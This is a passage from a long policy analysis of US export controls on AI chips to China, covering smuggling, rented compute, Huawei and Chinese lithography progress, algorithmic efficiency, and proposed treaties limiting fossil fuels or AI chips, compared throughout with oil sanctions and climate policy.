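The rule still has gaps. It exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, and an inspector may struggle to tell whether ByteDance is using a chip to recommend videos or to train a language model. The rule is also aimed at data centres in third countries, but the Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably rent from data centres inside the United States too. It thinks they do so less often because American agencies can collect intelligence there more easily. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau clear authority over remote use. The House of Representatives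 passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

### Proving where a chip is

CNAS recommends software that lets the owner of a chip prove that it is not in China. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other machine can answer for it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which sets a maximum distance:

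distance in kilometres ≤ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip that is supposed to be in southern Malaysia responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away and cannot be in China. If the response takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, and the test is inconclusive. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

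In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require controlled chips to have some way of verifying their location within six months of the act becoming law. ABC News still listed chip tracking among the Senate's pending proposals in November 2026. Nvidia has built optional location software for its customers, but smugglers have no reason to install it.

A tracking requirement could help with cases such as Megaspeed, because investigators would learn within hours that thousands of chips had stopped responding. It would do nothing about rented chips, because those are where their owners say they are. It could also hurt lawful sales. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips.

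### Stockpiling before a control

Buyers who expect a restriction try to stock up before it takes effect, much as oil owners in the green paradox extract faster when they expect limits. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered Nvidia chips worth 5 billion dollars, partly because they feared new controls. Only 1 billion dollars' worth was due to arrive that year, and the United States tightened its rules in October.

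Chinese companies also stockpiled the H20. They reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter when the licence requirement arrived and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Epoch AI puts China's total H20 imports before the ban at almost $18 billion, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Some of these chips were for immediate use, so the stockpile was smaller than that.

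Chinese chipmakers had months to buy machines while allied governments negotiated controls on them. Chip buyers had much less warning, because the Bureau can restrict a chip in days. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to about half in the first half of 2024. Weak orders from other countries exaggerate this increase, but lithography machines bought in that period can keep working for decades.

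Rented computing is harder to stockpile, because a reservation is of little use if the data centre has to stop serving the customer 90 days later. In November 2026, before the new rule, Chinese companies contacted data centres abroad to reserve capacity, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), which notes that Reuters relied on three unnamed people.

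### How much computing power each route supplies

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including rented chips, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst, working from demand and without knowing the first estimate, reached nearly the same figure but admitted to a good deal of guesswork.

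No single study divides this total among the routes. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from lawful imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Subtracting these and the smuggled chips leaves a rough figure for computing abroad:

| Route | H100 equivalents | Share of 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports and Chinese production | about 1.2 million | 43% |
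| Smuggling | 450,000 to 660,000 | 16–24% |
| Rented or owned abroad (the remainder) | 940,000 to 1.15 million | 34–41% |

These shares combine estimates from different researchers and dates, so each could be wrong by a large factor. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, a higher share because it leaves out computing abroad. CNAS has lower estimates for 2024, about 6 percent of the computing power China acquired for running models and 10 percent of what it acquired for training, but smuggling grew in 2025.

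Direct estimates of rented computing are even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. The upper figure is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing China uses, so the true figure is probably much closer to the lower one. The only separate estimate for subsidiaries is the claim of hundreds of thousands of chips.

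### The comparison with Russian oil

In December 2022 the European Union banned most seaborne imports of Russian crude oil. The G7 countries and their allies also barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude sold to other buyers for more than 60 dollars a barrel. Russia's exports hardly fell. India, which had bought very little Russian oil before the war, soon got more than a third of its oil imports from Russia.

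But the trade became less profitable. Before the war, Russia's main type of crude sold within a few dollars of the world price. The discount passed 30 dollars a barrel in early 2023 and later shrank to about 15. On exports of 5 million barrels a day, a 15-dollar discount costs about 27 billion dollars a year. To avoid Western shipping companies, Russia also had to assemble a fleet of old tankers, which the Kyiv School of Economics estimated cost about 10 billion dollars.

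This was close to the price cap's purpose. Western governments wanted Russian oil to stay on the market, because losing it would have raised prices everywhere, but they tried to reduce what Russia earned from it. A sanction with that aim can work even if Russia sells all its oil.

Chip controls make the buyer pay a premium, whereas Russia, as a seller, accepted a discount. If a smuggled chip costs twice the lawful price, a company with $1 billion to spend gets 20,000 H100s instead of 40,000. Rented chips carry no obvious premium, since $1.60 an hour is not a high price for an advanced chip. The controls are meant to limit computing power, so the extra cost counts as a success only if it leads Chinese companies to use less of it.

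Evasion and renting seem to have offset much of the effect of the chip controls on China. China accounted for 19 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the year to January 2023, most of which came before the first controls. At that share of the world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents, it would have had 3.8 million. Lawful imports and domestic production gave it 1.2 million, and evasion and renting raised this to 2.8 million. On that assumption, evasion and renting offset about 60 percent of the cut, slightly more than the leakage when a small oil producer closes its wells. If China would otherwise have bought 30 percent of the world's chips, they offset only about a third.

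Peter Wildeford assumed a tenfold American advantage in compute when he defended imperfect controls. American cloud companies own about 16 million H100 equivalents, roughly 13 times what China has from lawful imports and its own factories. The advantage falls to between five and six times when smuggling, foreign subsidiaries and rented computing are included. That is still a large lead, which supports his view that imperfect controls can work, but these routes have reduced the American advantage by about half.

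The argument is weaker if the aim is to stop China from training advanced models at all. A developer needs one large cluster to train such a model, and Chinese companies could rent one in Malaysia even while China as a whole was short of chips. The November rule matters more for this aim than further action against smuggling would, because it applies to the largest clusters and is easier to enforce. The Bureau has to deal with only a fairly small number of data-centre companies, all of which want to keep buying from Nvidia.

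## Substitutes for restricted chips: Chinese production and more efficient AI

Smuggled Nvidia chips are expensive, and the November rule makes rented ones harder to get. Chinese developers can also buy chips made in China or find algorithms that need fewer chips.

### Huawei's AI chips

Huawei, the phone and telecoms company, makes the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, the Ascend series. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says Huawei's own figures show that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). He did not give the shares or explain how Huawei counted them. The claim is plausible, since Chinese suppliers together already had more than half the market in July, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

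Chinese chipmakers' large share of their home market is weak evidence that their chips are good, because Nvidia can barely sell there. According to estimates in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026), Huawei's Ascend 910C runs language models at 60 to 70 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, and does 4-bit calculations at about a seventh of the speed of the newer B300. Huawei plans a new generation each year, with the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, and says each will double the computing power of the last. Three doublings from the 910C would bring the 970 roughly level with the B300, which Nvidia began selling in 2025.

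Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its clusters will soon hold up to 100,000, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But Huawei is short of chips. In September it said it had installed more than 1,000 of its 910C "supernodes". A full-size supernode has 384 chips, so 1,000 would contain at most 384,000, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. That is a little over 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, not counting any 910Cs installed in other ways.

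Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out by August, and Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200, according to Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*. Huawei's Xu has publicly urged suppliers to speed up and increase production. The company has also brought its launch dates forward, and *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026) reports that the training version of the Ascend 960 should arrive in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. But an earlier launch does not give Huawei more factory capacity, and the company has admitted that supply could not keep up, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

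China is short of both the factory capacity and the memory needed to make AI chips. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, has said that China's advanced factories cannot make enough chips for both phones and AI. American controls have also cut Huawei off from the latest high-bandwidth memory made by SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Ascend 950 uses memory that Huawei designed itself, but the company has said little about how much it can produce. If Huawei could get 1 million processors a year but memory for only 600,000, it could finish only 600,000 AI chips.

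Prices reflect these shortages. Suppliers' quotes for the Ascend 950DT rose by 20 to 50 percent in two months, mainly because memory became more expensive, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). The Straits Times puts the increase at 60 percent.

Chinese developers use Huawei's chips mostly to run models they have already trained. DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese AI companies, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for this purpose, but it and its main Chinese rivals still train largely on Nvidia chips. Training is harder to move to Huawei's chips because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so one fault can hold up the rest, and because most training software was written for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek has published tools that let programmers use the same code on Nvidia and Huawei chips. Huawei's chips also help with training indirectly, since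 using them to answer users' requests can free Nvidia chips for training.

### Making advanced chips without EUV machines

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has no EUV machines. It prints its most advanced chips with an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The best of these are immersion machines, which put a layer of water under the lens to focus the light more sharply. A standard formula gives the narrowest line a machine can print in one pass:

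line width ≈ 0.3 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. An immersion machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and has an aperture of 1.35, so the narrowest line it can print in one pass is about 43 nanometres wide. An EUV machine uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and typically has an aperture of 0.33, which lowers the limit to about 12 nanometres. Chips of the "7-nanometre" class, a marketing name rather than a measurement, need lines roughly 20 nanometres wide. SMIC can print these on immersion machines by splitting a pattern into several passes, a technique called multipatterning.

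If a process needs 30 extra passes and each ruins 2 percent of the remaining chips, only 55 percent survive (0.98 to the power of 30). In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) think China cannot effectively go beyond 7 nanometres without EUV. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre ones.

Huawei is more optimistic, saying that a technique called LogicFolding could let it use DUV machines to pack transistors as densely as a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, according to *Huawei* (2026) from the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu. Erich Grunewald, the researcher who argued with David Manheim about oil and chips, expected multipatterning to reach a hard limit at around 2 or 1.4 nanometres even if done perfectly. Huawei's target is at the edge of what he thought possible, and it concerns density, not the number of working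 chips or their cost.

SMIC also needs more DUV machines to increase its output. China imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024, and the Dutch government still lets some Chinese factories buy one immersion model. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, is meant to stop these sales. Chinese replacements are at an early stage. Shanghai Aishengna delivered its first five immersion machines in July 2026, for factories to test on much simpler 28-nanometre chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares planned Chinese output of five machines a year with ASML's 130. At five a year, China would take about 36 years to build as many machines as it imported between 2021 and 2024.

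### Forecasts of Chinese EUV machines

In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype light source for an EUV machine. The company said that 90 percent of the components were Chinese and that mass production was three to five years away. The prototype produces 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML needed about 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour, so 15 watts would be enough for only seven or eight an hour. A complete machine also needs mirrors, a vacuum chamber and a stage that positions the wafer to within about a nanometre.

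Korean specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) saw political motives in the announcement. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought China might want to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless. He said a Korean company could make a similar claim about its own light source, and it would mean just as little for commercial production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed out that state-funded projects have to show results.

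A separate Chinese project has built a prototype of a complete EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but that people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. According to James, it had not made any working chips as of August 2026.

Forecasts differ partly because they refer to different milestones:

| Source and date | Forecast |
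|---|---|
| ASML's chief executive, 2024 | China is 10 to 15 years behind |
| Dylan Patel, chip analyst, March 2026 | Fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030 |
| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s |
| Langdao Silex, October 2026 | Mass production of its EUV light source between 2029 and 2031 |
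| Experts cited by Jo, October 2026 | Doubtful that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade |

Low and colleagues base their dates on how long ASML took. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV for commercial production until 2019. If China had a comparable early machine in 2030, as Patel predicts, and then took half as long to reach commercial production, that production would start around 2036 or 2037. Patel and Low's group therefore disagree less about EUV than they seem to. They disagree more about DUV. Patel expects fully Chinese DUV machines about five years before Low's group expects factories to use them on a large scale.

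The weakness of Low's method is that it relies on a single precedent, since ASML is the only company that has ever built commercial EUV machines. China could be faster, because it knows which approach works and has generous state funding. It could also be slower, because ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, many of which China would have to learn to make itself. The late 2030s are a reasonable central guess, but it could be off by several years either way.

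### How long each control takes to work

Grunewald estimated in 2025 how long it would take before a new control affected Chinese AI systems:

| Control | What has to happen first | Effect of a control imposed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, then 6 to 18 months to develop a model | About 2027 |
| High-bandwidth memory and design software | Mostly somewhere in between | Between 2027 and 2030 |
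| Chipmaking machines | Several years before chip output suffers, then 1 to 2 years before AI systems do | About 2030 |

A company that needs chips to serve users would notice a shortage sooner, because it does not have to train anything first.

The oldest machine control fits this pattern. The Netherlands stopped an EUV machine from going to China in 2019, and Grunewald thought that by 2023 SMIC was clearly suffering from the lack of one. Huawei's present shortage thus results partly from decisions made years ago. If China cannot use its own EUV machines commercially until the late 2030s, the EUV ban will have limited its chip production for about 15 years.

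Because of this lag, an official who restricts chipmaking machines today will probably have left office before anyone can tell how well the policy worked, while the lost sales will show up in the next quarter's accounts.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese production

Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips before the controls, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Its Chinese rivals have since grown quickly. Biren, a smaller chip designer, had revenue of 184 million dollars in the first half of 2026, nearly 21 times as much as a year earlier, Hart reports. Nvidia told investors in August that its exclusion from China was helping competitors win customers and software developers. A chipmaker with guaranteed customers can fund research and learn from their complaints.

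But the Chinese government had wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. The lithography company SMEE was founded in 2002, and the government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States restricted its access to American technology. In 2026 Beijing held back imports of H200 chips that Washington was willing to allow, which suggests that it would have favoured Huawei whatever the United States did.

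Both arguments are partly right, but about different companies. The ban on Nvidia's best chips gives Huawei customers, while the controls on machines and memory limit how many chips it can make for them. The 910C is already sold out, so more customers cannot raise its output. Without any controls, Huawei could still order its processors from TSMC, as it did until 2020, and SMIC could buy EUV machines. Chinese AI chips would probably be better and more plentiful, although they would face much stronger competition.

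The controls have more clearly helped China's toolmakers. Chinese chip factories have little reason to use an unreliable Chinese lithography machine when they can buy a good one from ASML. But new machines need years of testing in working factories before they become reliable, and SMEE, a Chinese lithography company, had operated for more than two decades without gaining a noticeable share of the market. The controls gave Chinese factories a reason to do this testing, which state funding alone had not done. The United States is therefore limiting Chinese chip production now but will face a stronger Chinese tool industry in the 2030s.

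### Getting more from each chip

Better algorithms are the other substitute. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of AI capability that a given amount of compute yields. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), researchers measured how fast it has grown. They used the results of 179 models on 38 tests to give each model a single capability score, C, and then related it to the compute used in training, F:

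C = k × log F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models within a family differ in size but share the same training method. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

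That figure is very uncertain. The three Llama families separately give factors of about 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year.

Developers' own accounts support a high figure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) also revealed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this count includes the later stages of training, but a reply there points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models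 to have used more. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that better training methods let a model reach a higher level with the same compute or less, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

Chinese chips could in principle supply that much compute. A 910C does about 750 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 running at 35 percent of that speed could complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 44 days. No Chinese company has shown that it can keep so many Huawei chips working together on one training run. But if one could, China would already have enough domestic chips for a large training run, and the shortage would mainly affect other uses, such as experiments and serving users.

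### What a tenfold shortage of compute costs

Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American rival's compute, and that algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year. The Chinese developer can match the rival's present model once its algorithms are ten times as efficient:

delay in years = log(shortage) / log(annual gain) = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29

That is about 15 months. The answer depends on the rate of progress:

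| Annual gain in efficiency | Delay from a tenfold shortage |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months |

The delay would fall from 15 months to 10 if the developer also got enough chips to have 2.5 times as much compute each year.

But if the American rival's algorithms improve equally fast, it too will get ten times as much from its chips after 15 months, and will keep its tenfold advantage. The Chinese developer will only have reached the level its rival had 15 months earlier. Better algorithms therefore weaken a control meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach, such as designing a biological weapon, but may leave a relative lead intact.

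The capability scores from Ho and colleagues can be used to convert that lead into months. By their formula, a tenfold advantage in compute is worth 0.39 points (0.168 × ln 10). The best models improve by 0.55 points a year as compute grows and algorithms improve, so the follower would be about eight months behind the leader. If smuggled and rented chips reduce the American advantage to five to six times, the gap would be about six months. These estimates depend on the same uncertain value of k and on treating each country as one developer.

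The gap could also widen, because many new algorithms work better at larger scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A developer with few chips would gain much less from it.

Finding new algorithms also takes compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>. In this model, a laboratory with the same staff and a tenth of the compute would advance about 35 percent as fast. If it had to find every improvement itself, a sixfold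 annual efficiency gain would shrink to about 1.9-fold, and a tenfold compute shortage would delay the laboratory by about three and a half years instead of 15 months.

Leading developers still spend heavily on chips, as one would expect if compute still mattered. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

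Copying has the opposite effect, because Chinese laboratories do not have to discover every improvement themselves. They can read published research, hire people from rivals and train their models on answers from American models. They also publish many ideas of their own, which American companies can use on far more chips.

### Substitutes for fuel and for chips

A barrel of oil contains the same amount of carbon however far a car travels on it, so a limit of 80 million barrels a day limits emissions for as long as governments keep it. A limit on chips becomes weaker every year as AI training becomes more efficient. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a developer that loses half its chips will need less than five months of progress before it can train the same model on the rest, and in two years each chip will do the work of 36 today.

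Substitutes also help limits on fossil fuel extraction but weaken controls on AI chips. Solar panels and electric cars provide the energy and transport that people get from coal and oil with far less of the harm, which makes an extraction limit cheaper and easier to defend. Huawei's chips and better algorithms restore the capability that chip controls are meant to withhold, so supporters of the controls hope these substitutes arrive late.

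This contrast comes from the purpose of the policy more than from any difference between oil and chips. Substitutes also defeat an oil embargo, because it is meant to deny fuel to an enemy. South Africa had been making petrol from coal since 1955, and it built two much larger plants after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when exporters were refusing to supply it because of apartheid. The fuel was expensive and dirty, but it kept cars and army vehicles moving. Like China's chip industry, South Africa's coal-to-petrol industry existed before the restrictions and grew much faster because of them.

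### The gap between Chinese and American models

The best downloadable models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has estimated the gap at half a year, according to *Китай ще на крок ближче до чипової незалежності* (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Both figures are close to the six months implied by a five- to sixfold difference in compute, though that may be a coincidence given how uncertain the inputs are.

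Chatham House considers DeepSeek's success evidence that developers can adapt to a shortage of chips, and attributes that success to better use of memory and to synthetic (AI-generated) training data. This is a fair account of the algorithms, but DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough in January 2025, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

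The small gap between Chinese and American models is poor evidence that Chinese chips are good enough, since China's leading models still depend largely on Nvidia chips. It is also poor evidence that the controls have failed, because nobody knows how large the gap would be without them, and Chinese developers might have caught up or gone ahead. Comparisons of published models also leave out stronger models that American companies have trained but not released.

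When AI progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months means a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before. If that is right, a model six months behind the best is now almost twice as far behind in capability as one that was six months behind in 2023.

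Test scores also measure what one copy of a model can do, not how many copies a country can run, so they don't reflect the advantage in the number of AI agents that Peter Wildeford cited in defence of the controls.

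## Treaties to limit the world total of fossil fuels or AI chips

Countries that don't take part weaken both national drilling bans and controls on chip sales to China. A treaty that limited the world total would leave fewer countries outside. Several dozen governments want such a treaty for fossil fuels, but only researchers and campaigners have drawn up plans for one on AI chips.

### The proposed fossil fuel treaty

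Members of the proposed treaty would stop expanding oil, gas and coal production, phase out existing production fairly, and help poorer countries pay for the change. Vanuatu, a Pacific island country, called for it at the United Nations in 2022. A campaign statement, Fossil Fuel Treaty's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*, says 30 countries are now developing it, all in the Global South. Many of them are small island countries with no fossil fuel production to phase out.

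The campaign borrowed its structure from the 1968 treaty on nuclear weapons. Countries without these weapons promised not to get them, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, and every member kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The fossil fuel equivalents are a halt to expansion, a phase-out, and support for clean energy.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but the largest powers had a reason to want it, since it stopped other countries from getting weapons the powers already had. Under a fossil fuel treaty, the largest producers would give up income. A country that cuts fuel extraction can also raise the price of fuel and encourage other countries to extract more, whereas Sweden's decision to abandon its plans for a nuclear bomb in the 1960s had no such market effect.

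### The Santa Marta conference

Colombia and the Netherlands hosted the first international conference on moving away from fossil fuels in Santa Marta, a Colombian coal port, in April 2026. According to IISD's *High-level Segment of the First Conference on Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels* (2026), the 57 countries that attended account for a third of the world's fossil fuel consumption and a fifth of its production. The invitation-only meeting included Canada, Norway, Australia, Brazil and Nigeria, but not the four largest producers, China, the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

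Panama, Malawi and Ghana called for a treaty, but most governments were cautious. Some feared that it would take too long to negotiate or undermine the Paris Agreement, and one warned that it would drive away producing countries. Participants said that credit rating agencies had downgraded countries for announcing a phase-down, which penalises the first countries to act. The conference set up a scientific panel and working groups on national plans, finance and trade. IISD calls the outcomes largely procedural, and none of them obliges anyone to produce less. Tuvalu and Ireland will host a second conference in Tuvalu in 2027.

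The conference's 176-page report, published in June, recommends national plans, a shift of subsidies towards clean energy, and closer cooperation between fuel exporters and their customers. Mongabay (2026) reports that by then critics had reasons to doubt both hosts. A Dutch member of parliament said that her government had increased its fossil fuel subsidies that year, and Colombians had just elected a president who promised as much fracking as possible.

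Even without the largest producers, these 57 countries could reduce world use somewhat. If they cut their output by a tenth, which is 2 percent of the world total, producers outside the group would replace half of it under the elasticities from the earlier oil example, so world use would fall by 1 percent. But if the group also reduced its own consumption by the same amount, about 6 percent of what it uses, the world price would not change and world use would fall by the full 2 percent. Some delegates proposed a club of buyers and sellers, which could coordinate cuts in production and consumption.

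### The court's opinion and COP31

Supporters of a treaty also cite a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change from the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. The judges found that a country that fails to take appropriate action against emissions may be committing an internationally wrongful act. They said such failures could include producing fossil fuels, licensing exploration for them or subsidising them.

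A state commits the wrong by breaching its duty to protect the climate, so the opinion does not forbid new wells or limit output. The opinion is not binding in itself, and the four largest producers are hard to sue in the court because none of them accepts its general jurisdiction. It may matter more in national courts, where campaigners already challenge individual drilling projects. The campaign's statement summarises the opinion fairly, but calls it "just months" old when it was 16 months old.

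The statement is less complete on COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. The talks ended on 22 November 2026 without a cover decision, the text that normally sets out a conference's main political conclusions. Das (2026) reports in *COP31 ends with no major deal* that the final draft repeated the 1.5°C goal and proposed a large expansion of carbon capture and raising electricity's share of final energy use to 35 percent by 2035, but did not explicitly recognise a need to move away from fossil fuels.

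The campaign blames rich countries, above all the European Union, for blocking money that poorer countries need. Independent reporting confirms that finance was a major dispute. But Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the draft, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. It adds that delegates adopted a limited decision on support for workers and communities, although the campaign describes that decision as blocked.

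The campaign leaves out how many developing countries opposed stronger language on fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, count more than 100, from the Arab Group, the African Group and several others. They write for the Third World Network, which takes the side of developing countries, and they rely partly on unnamed sources. But half their count would still be well above the 30 countries that want a treaty.

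These groups refused to endorse a reference to Brazil's voluntary plan for moving away from fossil fuels, which would have been a much weaker step than a treaty. *Fossil-fuel roadmap presented at COP31* (Dunne, 2026) reports that the Brazilian official who presented the plan had called it "not a mandate". About 80 countries separately signed up to the electricity target, which does not limit any country's production. UN climate decisions need consensus, so a few exporters can block any text. A separate treaty would avoid that problem only by leaving those exporters out.

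### Plans to limit the world's AI chips

The AI researcher David Krueger has proposed dismantling the whole AI chip supply chain. Governments would shut down the factories that make advanced AI chips and remove the chips already in data centres. They would buy out the companies and offer to buy missing chips from anyone who handed them in, perhaps for well above the market price. Countries would check on each other and watch for former industry staff trying to start again in secret. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have improved slowly in recent years.

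Buying back the world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents would cost about 500 billion dollars at 25,000 dollars each. The cost could be lower because newer chips are cheaper for the same computing power, or higher if governments offered a generous premium. Buying out the companies would cost far more. Nvidia alone was worth over 4 trillion dollars at the end of 2025, because investors expected its profits to continue.

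*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let people keep AI chips but restrict what they do with them. It was drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the coalition's council could limit annual production.

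The draft treaty would also ban some AI research. A group of 16 H100s, small enough to stay undeclared, would take about two years to complete 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than three months. Scher and colleagues argue that without limits on research, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

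Other plans would let a market divide up a limited supply. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. The group presents the scenario, known as Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China jointly control new chips, and governments later sell tradable permits to build computing capacity and robots, with the revenue going to citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares this to a tax on capital that pays for a universal income, and points out that selling permits before anyone builds makes the tax harder to evade.

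The cap in Plan A is very loose compared with recent growth. *plan a by ai 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year, while the computing power of chips sold has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. The review also quotes an American cap of 5 billion H100 equivalents in 2032. American companies' current 16 million would reach about 4 billion by then if they grew 2.5-fold a year. The cap would therefore matter only if AI-run factories caused a much faster boom. The reviewer expects the cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious way to decide each country's share.

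Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes permits for large training runs instead. A developer would need permits according to how much compute it used and how risky independent evaluators judged its work to be:

permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

Suppose regulators issue 100 permits. If every developer has a multiplier of 1, they can use 100 units of compute between them. If safer practices bring all the multipliers down to 0.5, they can use 200. The scheme rewards caution, but it limits weighted risk rather than the amount of compute used or the number of chips produced. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold, and that Europe's carbon market issued too many permits at first.

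### Harmless uses and concentrated power

Every tonne of coal burned adds carbon dioxide to the air, so limiting coal directly reduces the harm. But most uses of AI chips are harmless. The same chip can be used to translate a letter, help design a medicine or train a dangerous model, and a production limit would restrict all three.

Critics of strict chip limits argue that the usual comparison with uranium is misleading. Large amounts of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can check that a reactor produces only electricity without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. To find dangerous work on AI chips, inspectors might have to look at what the customers are doing. Critics doubt that any technology could identify only the dangerous work while keeping everything else private.

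A partial solution is to connect chips with slow cables. Scher and colleagues point out that training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would allow people to use existing models but not train large new ones. Using slow cables would reveal little about customers. But it would restrict harmless training along with dangerous training, and it would stop working if developers learned to train with less data passing between chips.

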